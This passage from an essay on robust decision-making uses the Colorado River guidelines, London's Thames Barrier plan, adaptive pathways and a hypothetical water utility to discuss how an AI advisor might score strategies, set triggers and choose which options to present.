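The score for Supply Driven more than triples between the highest and the lowest demand. The plan's releases from Lake Powell follow the natural flow regardless of how full the lake is, so every extra acre-foot that people use upstream comes out of storage. Because those releases don't change with demand, Lake Mead receives the same water and the plan's score there stays at 71% under all six assumptions.

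Supply Driven ranks a clear third when demand is lower, but in the main results it looks about as weak as Basic Coordination. An advisor that reports a score from thousands of futures should also name the factors it did not vary, because a large ensemble can falsely appear to cover everything.

Finally, scores based on lake levels don't show who gives up the water. The agency modeled two versions of Supply Driven, one dividing the cuts by legal priority and the other proportionally. Both scored 24% at Lake Powell, but the difference between them could matter more to a farmer in Arizona than anything in the tables.

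### The web tool

In late 2023, the agency and the company Virga Labs also opened a website that let outsiders run the analysis. It came with hundreds of ready-made operating strategies, of the kind an optimizer can generate. Users could also design their own, which the site simulated in thousands of futures. They chose the performance goals, and the site calculated how robust each strategy was and where it failed.

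By November 2025, 791 people had registered to use the tool, and users had created 356 strategies. The Bureau of Reclamation credits the tool with a major role in designing the cuts and releases in Maximum Operational Flexibility. The tool also helped three federal agencies define the goals behind Lake Powell's operation in Enhanced Coordination. These two alternatives scored highest, which fits the idea that testing and revising improves strategies but doesn't prove it, since they also impose the deepest cuts, which could explain their scores.

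It is less clear how much the site taught its users. The agency assumes many of them learned a lot, but its evidence is the number of users and their repeat visits.

Setting the goals for this kind of analysis took a long time. The draft contains more than 100 robustness and vulnerability analyses for 17 resources, including water deliveries, electricity, fish and air quality. For each resource, the agency needed three to six meetings with specialists to agree on what counts as acceptable. An AI advisor with access to a simulator could do the computing, but it would still have to get those thresholds from people.

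### How it ended

The draft did not name a preferred alternative because the agency hoped the seven states would agree on a plan and wanted to give them time. They did not agree, and the winter of 2025–2026 brought the lowest snowpack on record. By August the two lakes together held 12.5 million acre-feet, about a quarter of their capacity and less than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

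The final statement, published in July, had a preferred alternative that was not among the original five. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Description of Alternatives* (2026) presents it as a ten-year framework under which the government will issue new operating guidelines about every two years. The government adopted the framework on August 21, along with the first guidelines, for 2027 and 2028, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). The framework allows yearly releases from Lake Powell of 5 to 12 million acre-feet and cuts of up to 3 million to Arizona, California and Nevada, but leaves nearly everything within those limits to be decided.

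Such a loose framework is hard to score, because its performance depends on guidelines that nobody has written yet. The agency therefore simulated one representative way of running it. The results for futures in which the river averages less than 10 million acre-feet a year from 2027 to 2036 show the trade-offs most clearly:

| Alternative | Months with Powell above 3,500 feet | Months with Mead below 975 feet |
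| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 87% | 56% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 72% | 59% |
| Preferred framework, representative version | 62% | 49% |

These are shares of months, so they can't be compared with the earlier shares of futures. The framework protects Lake Powell less than the other two and Lake Mead somewhat more. The Bureau of Reclamation found that, in conditions like the driest decade on record, the framework protects both lakes about as well as the most protective alternatives, with average cuts close to those of Supply Driven. That is a good result for a compromise. Adding the framework looks like the fifth step of the loop, because the analysts added it as a sixth alternative after seeing the trade-offs among the first five.

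But the government has not promised to run the river the way the agency simulated it. The Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026), the legal document that adopts the framework, says the department is not adopting the specific cuts in the model or the way the model divides them. The favorable figures show what is possible within the framework, and future guidelines could do worse.

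The robustness results therefore influenced the decision but didn't determine it. They helped people design the alternatives and showed how the lakes and water users would fare across the ranges that the framework permits. The Department of the Interior lists the long drought, the record-low storage, the weakness of the old rules and the failure of the states to agree as the key factors in its choice. It doesn't list a robustness score. Maximum Operational Flexibility had the best scores for both lakes in the draft, but the government did not choose it. Robustness at the lakes was only one consideration, because deeper cuts hurt the people who lose the water. Parts of several alternatives would also need new legal powers or agreements, which a simulation assumes already exist.

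The analysis could not settle the dispute over who takes the cuts. If the total cut is 1.5 million acre-feet, including an assumed 0.25 million for Mexico, Arizona would lose about 1.16 million and California nothing under the legal priorities in the agency's model. Under a proposal that the three downstream states made in May 2026, Arizona would lose 0.76 million and California 0.44 million. Both divisions save the same amount of water, so choosing between them is a question of law and fairness that simulating more futures would not answer.

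### The missing strategies

Some critics thought the draft offered the wrong choices. Audubon's *Conservation Groups' Joint Comment Letter* (2026) argued that reallocating scarcity would not stabilize the reservoirs, and that the rules must also encourage people to use less water overall. The groups urged the agency to build a new plan from the parts that the analysis showed to work, rather than pick one of the five alternatives. The Colorado River District's *Comments regarding Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies* (2026) called for "bold and meaningful changes" and warned that without substantial ones, the imbalance between supply and use would continue. The district represents water users upstream of Lake Powell, who would benefit if the downstream states took the cuts, but the agency's own figures support the warning. In the driest futures, Lake Mead is below 975 feet about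 half the time or more, even under the three most protective plans. The Bureau of Reclamation concedes that even unprecedented cuts may not be enough in such futures.

A robustness ranking can't show whether every strategy on the list cuts too little. Maximum Operational Flexibility came first among five alternatives, none of which included cuts of more than 4 million acre-feet a year. A plan with a limit of 5 million might have done better or might have been intolerable for farms and cities, but the ranking didn't include one.

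The simulations can hint that the list is missing a strategy, because they show the futures in which every listed strategy fails. If an advisor finds such futures, it should describe them to the decision maker and return to the first step to look for a strategy that could cope with them. For the water utility, a drought that empties the river would ruin every plan to build a treatment plant, whatever its size. The board would need a different kind of strategy, such as a second source of water.

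## Planning to change course: adaptive pathways

Building in stages earns 70 million at high demand only if the utility sees the growth coming and finishes the later stages in time. This condition is implicit in the payoff table but explicit in an adaptive pathway, which is a sequence of actions where planners use observed signals to decide when to start the next one.

### When an action stops meeting its goal

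*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a ten-step method for designing such plans. Its central idea is the adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which an action no longer meets the plan's objectives. The date when those conditions arrive is the action's sell-by date, which differs between scenarios. For example, the first stage of the utility's plant reaches its tipping point when demand exceeds its capacity. That could happen in seven or eight years if data centers come, and might never happen if demand stays low.

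Haasnoot and colleagues illustrated the method with the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. The first two steps are to define success and to find where the present policy would fall short. They defined success as a century with no floods, no harm to nature, and water shortages no more than about once in ten years. They estimated that the existing policy would meet this standard for about 30 years.

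The third step is to list possible actions, and the fourth is to estimate how long each would work. These are some of the estimates for water supply:

| Action | Sell-by date |
| --- | --- |
| Make the current water levels more flexible | 2030–2040 |
| Raise the lake by 0.1 meters in spring | 2050–2060 |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 |
| Raise the lake by 0.6 meters in spring | 2070–2090 |
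| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 |

In the fifth step, the analysts draw the possible sequences like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, with stations where planners can change to another line. All complete routes meet the goal, so people can choose between them by cost and side effects. Some routes make little sense, such as starting with the biggest construction project, which could turn out to be unnecessary and which the government could still build later.

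Some actions close off others. If the government protected the area from floods with much bigger pumps and kept the lake at its present level, it would rule out every water supply measure that needs a higher lake. An option can also disappear while nobody is using it. Haasnoot and colleagues did not expect the government to need a much higher lake before 2080, but they suggested rules on where and how people may build, so that the government could still raise the lake then.

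The sixth step is to pick a few preferred routes that suit people with different outlooks. Supporters of government control, environmentalists and believers in markets would end up on different routes, but all of them could start with more efficient water use. In the seventh step, planners add signposts, the quantities to monitor, and triggers, the values at which they start the next action. In the last three steps, they write down what to do now and what can wait, carry out the first actions, and keep monitoring.

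The dates in the table are based on expert judgment and earlier model results, and depend heavily on the goal. Newer results suggested that these dates fit a stricter goal of only one shortage in 100 years. If one shortage in ten years is acceptable, the existing policy might last about 50 years instead of 30. Haasnoot and colleagues note that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague on purpose, which makes it hard to say when a plan has stopped working.

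### Reading the signal in time

Suppose the next stage delivers water six years after the utility decides to expand. Demand is now at 70% of the first stage's capacity, and in the high-demand scenario it grows by four percentage points a year. To finish exactly when demand reaches 100%, the utility has to decide when demand is at 76%. Each year of delay after that costs 10 million, the same as a year's delay in getting the land.

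| Demand when the utility decides | Years late | Payoff of building in stages at high demand | Its largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 76% | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| 80% | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 84% | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 88% | 3 | 40 | 60 |
| 92% | 4 | 30 | 70 |
| 96% | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| 100% | 6 | 10 | 90 |

The large plant's largest regret is 80 million, so minimax regret favors building in stages as long as that earns more than 20 million at high demand. At 20 million the two plans tie, and below that minimax regret favors the large plant. By this measure, a utility that would decide to expand only once its plant is full should build the large plant at the start.

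A later trigger may be better than the earliest one. At 80% the largest regret is still 40 million, because it comes from the low-demand scenario. The board can therefore collect another year of data without raising its largest regret, though it earns 10 million less if demand is high.

A board that favors the staged plan for its expected value can accept a delay of about two years in the expansion, compared with five under minimax regret. If low demand has a 30% chance, building in stages can have the highest expected value only if it earns at least about 46 million at high demand. If the expansion comes three years late, either the small plant or the large plant has a higher expected value, whatever the chance of high demand.

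Preparation can allow a later decision. If the utility got its permits in advance and this cut the lead time from six years to four, it could decide at 84% and still finish on schedule.

A trigger can also go off by mistake. One hot summer might push demand from 75% to 81% and lead the board to expand just before demand falls back. If the unneeded stage costs 30 million, the payoff at low demand falls from 60 million to 30 million and the largest regret rises to 70 million, which is still less than the large plant's. The board could wait for two high years in a row, but then the expansion would come two years late when the growth is real.

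The opposite error is to miss the signal. If nobody acts until the expansion is eight years late, the staged plan loses 10 million at high demand. If the board treats the missed signal as a separate scenario, the staged plan's regret there is 110 million, so under minimax regret the board would choose the large plant, however unlikely the mistake is. If the board instead averages over the chance of missing the signal, the staged plan still earns more than 20 million on average at high demand, as long as the utility catches the signal more than 37.5% of the time. I find averaging more sensible, because the utility can estimate and improve how often it catches the signal.

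With these figures, a missed signal costs 80 million and a false alarm costs 30 million. If demand will be either high or low, the board should expand as soon as the chance of high demand passes 30/110, or about 27%.

### London's flood defenses

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates in east London that closes when a very high tide or a storm would send water over the walls upstream. It is part of a system that includes 330 kilometers of walls and embankments. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, plans the system's future under Thames Estuary 2100, an adaptive plan it published in 2012.

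The plan's triggers are physical conditions, and the agency uses forecasts to turn them into dates. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), a fact sheet about the plan, gives these thresholds:

| What to watch | Threshold | What must be finished by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closures of the barrier | 50 a year on average | Raising the walls upstream by 0.5 meters |
| Extreme water level at Southend, near the sea | 5.24 meters | Raising the walls downstream by 0.3 or 0.6 meters |
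| Extreme water level at the barrier | 6.5 meters | An improved or new barrier, and walls downstream another 1 to 1.5 meters higher |

("Extreme" means a level that the water has a 0.1% chance of reaching in any year, measured from the national zero point for heights.)

The limit of 50 closures gives engineers enough time between closures to maintain the barrier and keep it reliable, as Brand and Haigh explain in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*. Using an average prevents a false alarm like the one a single-year trigger would have raised in 2013–14. The barrier closed 50 times that year, more than a fifth of the roughly 221 closures since 1982, according to Rosanes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*.

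The agency reviews its indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, as the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes. The first review, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), found that the sea had risen by about 4.5 millimeters a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan had projected. The latest full update came in 2023. (A further monitoring review followed in August 2026, which the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) lists.)

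The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes three changes to the plan's timing. The deadline for raising the walls upstream moved from 2065 to 2050. Brand and Haigh attribute this to a simulation that estimated future barrier closures from sea levels, tidal cycles, storm surges, river flows and forecast accuracy. The deadline for choosing what to do about the barrier moved from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. Downstream, the agency now allows 10 to 15 years for planning the higher walls, instead of five. Two of these changes corrected the lead time, and monitoring only the sea would not have shown that they were needed.

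The revised dates may already be too late. In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because it closes more often than they had expected. A new barrier could take 30 years to build, so the decision would be due between 2020 and 2030. Even under the official plan, which needs the new defenses by 2070, a decision in 2040 would leave no room for delay if construction took that long. The agency replied that it was assessing options, including upgrading or replacing the barrier.

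### What the advisor has to write down

"Build in stages" is too short to be a usable recommendation. The board also needs to know what to do now, what to watch, which value should trigger the next stage, who acts on it, and when to review the plan. For the utility, the advisor could write:

| Part of the plan | For the water utility |
| --- | --- |
| First step | Build the first stage, buy the land for the later ones and apply for their permits |
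| What to avoid | Selling the spare land, or laying out the first stage so that it can't grow |
| Signposts | Peak demand, signed contracts with large customers, and how long permits take |
| Trigger | Demand, including signed contracts, reaches 80% of capacity |
| Who acts | The general manager starts the next stage within 60 days unless the board votes to stop it |
| Review | Every two years, or at once if the lead time grows |

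If early permits cut the lead time to four years, a trigger of 80% leaves a year to spare, which is enough to check whether a high reading was due only to a hot summer.

When people plan to change course, they often leave out who acts. The Dutch Delta Programme, the national plan for flood safety and fresh water, has a Signal Group with experts from the weather service, research institutes and government agencies. According to its yearly letter (Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma, 2024), the group watches for changes in physical and economic conditions, in knowledge and technology, and in what politicians and the public want. It then advises the Delta Commissioner, who oversees the programme, on whether these are reasons to change course, but it can't start any work itself. An evaluation from Deltaprogramma (2022) recommended making the group more visible and reconsidering its mandate. In September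 2026 the commissioner presented a review whose main conclusion was that the country must adapt faster, according to *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, a statement from the regional water authority HHNK.

AI agents could do some of the monitoring, though published trials of agents in this role are hard to find. The simulation that moved London's deadline is an ordinary program that planners run when they need it. An agent could read permit applications, council minutes and data center announcements every week, which no utility has the staff to do. It could also track how long recent permits took and recalculate the latest safe decision date each time. This would have been useful in London, where planning took two or three times as long as the plan assumed.

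Monitoring more signposts also produces more false alarms. If an agent follows 20 independent signposts and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, there will be at least one false alarm in about 64% of years. Announcements are especially unreliable, since a developer may approach several utilities and build in only one place. After a few false alarms, a busy manager will probably stop reading the messages. The agent should therefore report the measured value next to the trigger, with the document it came from, and the board should decide beforehand which signals count.

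### Cost, politics and delay

Flexibility costs money, so the staged plan earns less than the small plant unless demand is high. In London, the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* states that the agency needs the right to the land for every option until it chooses one. The agency is considering two riverside areas of 4 and 7 square kilometers for a new barrier, in a region where land is in very high demand.

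An advisor can answer this objection by estimating the cost of flexibility and recommending against it when the cost is too high. The agency, for example, expects London to need a barrier with locks and a second set of gates by 2120, but does not think the expense is justified yet, so it may build something simpler first and convert it later.

The acceptable price of flexibility depends on the decision rule. If keeping the later stages possible cost the utility the same extra sum at every level of demand, the staged plan would still be the best choice under minimax regret up to a sum of 40 million. Under expected value, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% for the three demand levels, it would be the best choice only up to 2.5 million. A board that relies on regret could badly overpay for flexibility, so it should look at both figures.

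Politicians can also ignore a trigger, which is a harder problem. Rosanes reports doubts inside the Environment Agency about whether it can raise the walls upstream at all, because it would have to involve so many landowners. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion, and nobody has settled who would pay. Haasnoot and colleagues concede that politics has always been a source of deep uncertainty, and suggest having plans ready for times when support is high, such as a dry year.

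A rule that starts the next stage automatically unless the board votes against it can help a little, because ignoring the trigger then requires a public decision. The Colorado River's two-year guidelines do the opposite, reopening most choices each time. London's reviews show that monitoring can change an official plan, but moving a deadline on paper is much easier than finding £20 billion, which London has not yet had to do.

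It is also unclear whether adaptive plans do better than fixed ones in the long run. Haasnoot and colleagues quote earlier researchers' point that following one plan over time proves little unless a competing plan runs alongside it, and the Thames can't follow two plans at once. Haasnoot and colleagues tested their own approach on paper, using a simplified case.

Finally, "keep your options open" can be an excuse for putting off a decision. Haasnoot and colleagues count it as an advantage that a pathways map shows how long a decision can wait when the politics are unfavorable, but a reluctant board can use the same information to justify delay. London's 2012 plan favored two options for the barrier. The 2023 update kept all the options open because their costs and benefits had moved closer together. That is a reason to keep comparing them, but also to choose one, since a wrong choice among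 similar options does little harm.

Waiting makes sense if useful information will arrive before a fixed date. The Environment Agency has promised to reassess the options by 2030 and decide by 2040, so critics can hold it to those dates. An advisor can likewise tell the water utility the last safe date for a decision and the cost of missing it. Once demand passes 76%, each further year of delay costs 10 million if demand turns out to be high.

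## Choosing which options to show

Suppose the water utility's manager asks the advisor for two plans to put before the board. One reasonable rule selects the small plant and the staged plan. Another selects the small plant and the large one, omitting the staged plan even though it has the best worst case and the smallest maximum regret of the four. The rules differ mainly in whether they suit a board that must choose before it knows the demand, as the first does, or one that can choose afterward, as the second does.

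### Undominated options

When a person has several goals and the advisor doesn't know how the person weighs them, the advisor can start by removing options that are worse all round. Write *G*(*a*, *j*) for the score of option *a* on goal *j*. Then

An option *a* stays on the list unless another option *b* dominates it, meaning that *G*(*b*, *j*) ≥ *G*(*a*, *j*) for every *j* and *G*(*b*, *j*) > *G*(*a*, *j*) for at least one *j*.

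Say the board cares about the average payoff, at the original odds of 30%, 50% and 20%, and about the worst payoff:

| Strategy | Average payoff | Worst payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build small | 71 | 10 |
| Build in stages | 69.5 | 60 |
| Build large | 56 | 20 |
| Wait | 38 | -60 |

Building in stages does better on both goals than either the large plant or waiting, so two options remain. The board can choose between them now because it only needs to know its own priorities.

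The list tends to grow with the number of goals. If the board treats the payoff at each level of demand as a separate goal, no strategy dominates another, so all four stay on the list. An advisor with six goals and thirty options may not be able to remove any.

An advisor can shorten such a list by looking for a few options that come close to the best under every possible weighting of the goals. Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Algorithms for k-Regret Minimizing Sets*, prove that finding the best such set in a database is NP-complete with three or more attributes, so they use approximations for large databases. The problem is easy with the utility's two goals. A board that scores options by a weighted average of the two columns prefers building in stages once the worst payoff gets about 3% of the weight. A board that gives the worst payoff no weight would lose only 1.5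 million by building in stages. The advisor could therefore show the staged plan alone and be within 1.5 million of the best choice for every such board.

### Rules for a range of probabilities

Now suppose the board cares only about expected value, but the experts can't agree on the odds. They accept a 30% chance of low demand and put high demand anywhere between 10% and 30%, with the rest on middle demand. Such a range of probability distributions is a credal set. (The idea also appears in the theory of AI agents, where Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use it for things like the behavior of people around a robot.)

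Write *E*(*a*, *p*) for the expected value of option *a* under distribution *p*. Three rules extend the usual one to a credal set:

- **E-admissibility** keeps *a* if there is some *p* in the set with *E*(*a*, *p*) ≥ *E*(*b*, *p*) for every *b*. In other words, *a* is best under at least one credible distribution. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) credits this rule to the philosopher Isaac Levi.
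- **Maximality** keeps *a* unless a single rival *b* has *E*(*b*, *p*) > *E*(*a*, *p*) for every *p* in the set.
- **Interval dominance** keeps *a* if its highest expected value is at least as high as the lowest expected value of every rival.

All three keep the small plant and building in stages, and drop the other two options. The small plant is best on one side of the 22% switching point, and building in stages is best on the other. The large plant reaches at most 60 million, which is less than the 69 million minimum for building in stages.

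The rules can give different results on a longer list. The next table adds two invented options. A medium plant pays 75, 80 and 35 million at low, middle and high demand, and a small plant on a second site pays 75, 85 and 12 million.

| Strategy | Expected value if high demand has a 10% chance | If it has a 30% chance | Rules that keep it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build small | 79 | 63 | All three |
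| Build in stages | 70 | 69 | All three |
| Medium plant | 74 | 65 | Maximality, interval dominance |
| Small plant, second site | 74.7 | 60.1 | Interval dominance |
| Build large | 52 | 60 | None |
| Wait | 48 | 28 | None |

The second site is worse than the first at every credible probability, so it should not be on the list. Interval dominance keeps it because that test compares only the ends of the ranges, and 74.7 is above 69. The medium plant is harder to judge. No single option beats it at every credible probability, but at each one either the small plant or the staged plan is better.

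*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) proves that each of these sets contains the stricter one before it. Troffaes gives an example with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. E-admissibility keeps three bets, maximality four and interval dominance five. The bet that maximality keeps and E-admissibility drops is the safest of the six. It pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, and its lowest expected payoff is the highest. Troffaes defends dropping it because choosing at random between two of the other bets, with chances of 20% and 80%, gives an expected 2.40 whichever way the coin lands. The same argument works against the medium plant, because a fair coin toss between the small plant and building in stages has an expected value of 66 to 74.5 million over the range. But maximality seems the better rule for a board that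 won't choose at random and might want a compromise.

Interval dominance is still useful as a quick first filter. With thirty options it takes 60 calculations of a highest or lowest expected value, while maximality takes 870.

These rules suit someone who has to choose now and can pick a best guess from the range. The list gets shorter as the evidence improves. If a new forecast narrows the chance of high demand to between 10% and 20%, all three rules leave only the small plant from the original four options.

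With poor evidence, though, the rules may keep everything. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty*, let the decision maker limit the number of options in advance. One version of their method picks the set *S* with the smallest

loss(*S*) = max over *b* outside *S* of { min over *a* in *S* of ( max over *p* of [*E*(*b*, *p*) − *E*(*a*, *p*)] ).

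A list's loss is the most a person could gain, in expected value, by swapping the best substitute on the list for an option left off it. If the utility's advisor may show only one plan, it should show the small plant. The board would then miss at most 6 million by not seeing the staged plan, whereas it could miss up to 9 million if the advisor showed the staged plan instead. If the advisor may show two plans, it shows both, and the loss is negative, which means that no omitted plan is worth swapping in.

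### The regret of a set

Viappiani and Boutilier approached the problem from recommender systems, such as a website that suggests a few cars. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, summarize a measure they had introduced in 2009, called setwise max regret. It assumes that the person will take the best member of the set once the uncertainty is gone. With *P*(*a*, *s*) again standing for a payoff,

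largest regret(*S*) = max over *s* of [ (max over all *b* of *P*(*b*, *s*)) − (max over *a* in *S* of *P*(*a*, *s*)) ].

Only the better member counts in each scenario:

| Pair | Regret at low demand | Regret at middle demand | Regret at high demand | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small and large | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Small and stages | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Large and wait | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
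| Stages and wait | 0 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Large and stages | 40 | 15 | 0 | 40 |
| Small and wait | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The best pair leaves out building in stages, the most robust single strategy. The best set of three (small, large and waiting) also leaves it out and has zero regret. The measure favors strategies that are best in a particular scenario, because one that is second best everywhere adds nothing once the best strategy for each scenario is on the list. An advisor that starts with the best single strategy and adds a second therefore can't find the best pair. Nakharutai and colleagues give a similar example, in which the best single option out of five is not in the best pair.

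Viappiani and Boutilier designed the measure for uncertainty about the user's values, which can be resolved as soon as the user sees the options. A car buyer, for example, may know at once which of three cars they prefer. The board, however, won't know future demand for years.

Unwanted options distort this measure too. If the list includes the offer of 160 million for the water rights, the best pairs would each contain the sale and either the large plant or the staged plan. The advisor should therefore again remove such options first.

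A single unlikely case can also determine the result. *Finding Average Regret Ratio Minimizing Set in Database* (2018) raises this objection about users with improbable preferences and minimizes average regret instead. In the utility's case, if high demand has a chance of less than about 7% and low demand has a 30% chance, the pair of the small plant and waiting has the lowest average regret of all six pairs but the highest maximum regret. Average regret is the better measure if the board trusts those odds, but unlike maximum regret, it requires odds.

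### When the board has to guess

Suppose the board receives the best pair, small and large, but has to choose before it knows the demand. Let *q* be the chance that it picks the right plant for the scenario, which is the small one at low or middle demand and the large one at high demand. Its average payoff in each scenario, in millions, is

low demand: 80*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 + 60*q*

middle demand: 90*q* + 60(1 − *q*) = 60 + 30*q*

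high demand: 100*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 + 90*q*

Building in stages earns 60, 75 and 70 million at low, middle and high demand. The pair does better at middle demand if *q* is above 1/2, and at low or high demand if *q* is above 2/3. So the pair beats the staged plan in every scenario only if the board picks the right plant more than two times in three.

The board has to be this accurate within each scenario. A board that always builds small is right 80% of the time at the original odds, but when demand is high it is always wrong and earns 10 million. If the board cares only about the average over the original odds, and is equally accurate in every scenario, it needs to be right about 62% of the time.

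It is hard to forecast demand decades ahead correctly two times in three. Conformal prediction sets guarantee that the right answer is usually on the list, but that doesn't help a board that can't tell which answer it is. An advisor that shows the small and large plants should therefore say what evidence will distinguish them and when it will arrive, such as a signed contract with a data center by spring. If it can't, it should put the staged plan back on the list.

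### Plans prepared in advance

The advisor can also design several plans together, so that at least one works in each scenario. This approach is K-adaptability, where *K* is the number of plans. When all the decisions wait until the scenario is known, researchers call it min-max-min optimization, because they write it in terms of costs:

min over plans *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ of { max over *s* of ( min over *i* of cost(*xᵢ*, *s*) ).

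The designer chooses the set of plans with the lowest worst-case cost, assuming the person will use the cheapest prepared plan for whichever scenario occurs. In the utility's table, preparing the small and large plants guarantees at least 80 million, compared with 70 million for the small plant and the staged plan, and 60 million for the staged plan alone. To prepare both plants, the utility would pay for two designs and two sets of permits, then sign one construction contract when it knows the demand.

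*Approximation Algorithms for Min-max-min Robust Optimization and K-Adaptability under Objective Uncertainty* (2021) gives the example of a network in which any part may fail. The planner prepares several routes so that, if possible, at least one stays usable after each failure. The same reasoning applies to evacuation routes. *Faster Algorithms for Min-max-min Robustness for Combinatorial Problems with Budgeted Uncertainty* (2018) mentions that planners have to fix these in advance.

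In *A K-adaptability Approach to Proton Radiation Therapy Robust Treatment Planning*, Qiu, Ajdari and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on data from five patients with head and neck cancer. A proton beam can miss part of a tumor if the patient lies a few millimeters out of position or the protons stop too early. Standard practice is to use one plan that copes with all such errors. Qiu and colleagues simulated 57 combinations of errors and computed sets of plans from which staff could pick the best one each day. The table shows how much these sets raised the lowest dose anywhere in the tumor in the worst case, compared with the single plan. The prescribed dose was 57 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation.

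| Plans prepared | Average improvement (gray) |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 2.34 |
| 5 | 2.57 |
| 57 | 4.52 |

Five plans captured more than half of the possible gain, and about 15 captured all of it. Qiu and colleagues consider up to five reasonable, because checking each plan takes the clinic time and staff. But the gains depend on knowing which errors apply on the day. They assume that the clinic can measure exactly where the protons stop, which current technology can't yet do. Patients would gain less if staff sometimes picked the wrong plan.

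A variant of the method, which started each set with the single all-purpose plan and then added others, needed about 30 plans to get the full gain. Like the advisor that starts with the staged plan, it relied too heavily on a plan that was tolerable everywhere.

In *Bounding the Optimal Number of Policies for Robust K-Adaptability*, Kurtz (2024) proves that if *n* uncertain quantities affect only the costs, *n* + 1 prepared plans do as well in the worst case as an unlimited number. The proof requires that the uncertain quantities form a convex set (if two points are possible, so is every point between them) and that each plan's cost is a concave function of them. The 10% to 30% range for the probability of high demand meets these conditions because expected values change linearly with the probability, so the utility would never need more than two strategies to protect its worst expected value.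 Demand itself does not meet them because the small plant's payoff rises and then falls as demand grows. Adding a third strategy, waiting, then raises the guaranteed payoff from 80 to 90 million. Far more plans can be needed if uncertainty determines whether a plan is possible, as with land for the later stages.

### Nearly as good, but different

Energy models often have a single cheapest answer but leave out things that people care about. Energy modelers address this with a method called "modeling to generate alternatives". They first find the cheapest energy system, then allow the cost to rise by a few percent and search for systems that differ as much as possible from the first, for instance by using much less wind power. A community that opposes wind turbines can then see what it would cost to avoid them.

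With expected values instead of costs, and a tolerance *t*, the rule has two steps:

near-optimal set = all *a* with *E*(*a*) ≥ (1 − *t*) × *E*(best)

next option = the member of this set that differs most from those already on the list.

At the original odds, the small plant has the best expected value, 71 million. With a tolerance of 5%, the cutoff is 67.45 million, so building in stages qualifies at 69.5 million. The large plant would qualify only with a tolerance of more than 21%. The board might then choose the staged plan because it spreads the disruption for the neighbors over several years, a factor the payoff table doesn't include.

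The rule suits a person who will choose now and whose goals the model doesn't fully cover. It also makes sense when the estimates are rough, because a lead of 1.5 million means little if the errors are around 10 million. But it takes the odds as given. At odds of 30%, 60% and 10%, the staged plan is 11% behind the small plant, so a tolerance of 5% would exclude the staged plan. A board that disputes the odds should use a credal rule instead.

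### Matching the rule to the reader

The rules give two different pairs for the utility, depending on what the advisor does not know and when the board will choose:

| Rule | What the advisor does not know | When the person chooses | Pair for the utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undominated options | How the person weighs the goals | Now | Small, stages |
| Credal rules | The exact odds | Now, before the scenario is known | Small, stages |
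| Regret of a set | The person's values, or the scenario | Once these are known | Small, large |
| K-adaptability | The scenario | Once it is known, from plans prepared earlier | Small, large |
| Near-optimal alternatives | Goals missing from the model | Now | Small, stages |

Often the advisor won't know whether the board can wait to learn the demand before choosing. The advisor can ask, or it can show the small plant, the large plant and the staged plan. If the board learns the demand first, the largest regret with these three options is 20 million, the same as with the best pair. If it doesn't, it can choose the staged plan.

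### How many options, and how different

Adding an option never makes a set worse by the regret measure. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, note that an advisor therefore has no reason to show fewer options than the limit, unless a longer list has a cost, such as the user's attention. In the utility's case, the best sets of each size are:

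| Size | Best set | Largest regret | Guaranteed payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Stages | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | Small, large | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | Small, large, wait | 0 | 90 |
| 4 | All | 0 | 90 |

If each extra plan cost 15 million to prepare, two plans would give the best guaranteed payoff and three would give the lowest regret. Preparing all four would not be the best choice by either measure.

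A longer list can also hurt people who make mistakes. Suppose the board has to guess among the small plant, the large plant and waiting, and is equally likely to pick either wrong option when it makes a mistake. To beat the staged plan in every scenario, it has to be right 76% of the time, up from 67%, because it might now choose to wait and lose 60 million at high demand. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) account for such errors in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* by giving each user a chance of picking the wrong option from the set.

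Picking the options with the highest expected values can fill a list with near-duplicates. If a language model proposes three versions of the small plant, worth 71, 70.8 and 70.6 million on average, they take the first three places, ahead of building in stages. Viappiani and Boutilier warn that such "top *k*" lists are generally poor sets. They argue for including options that would each be very good for some plausible user, rather than measuring variety by product features.

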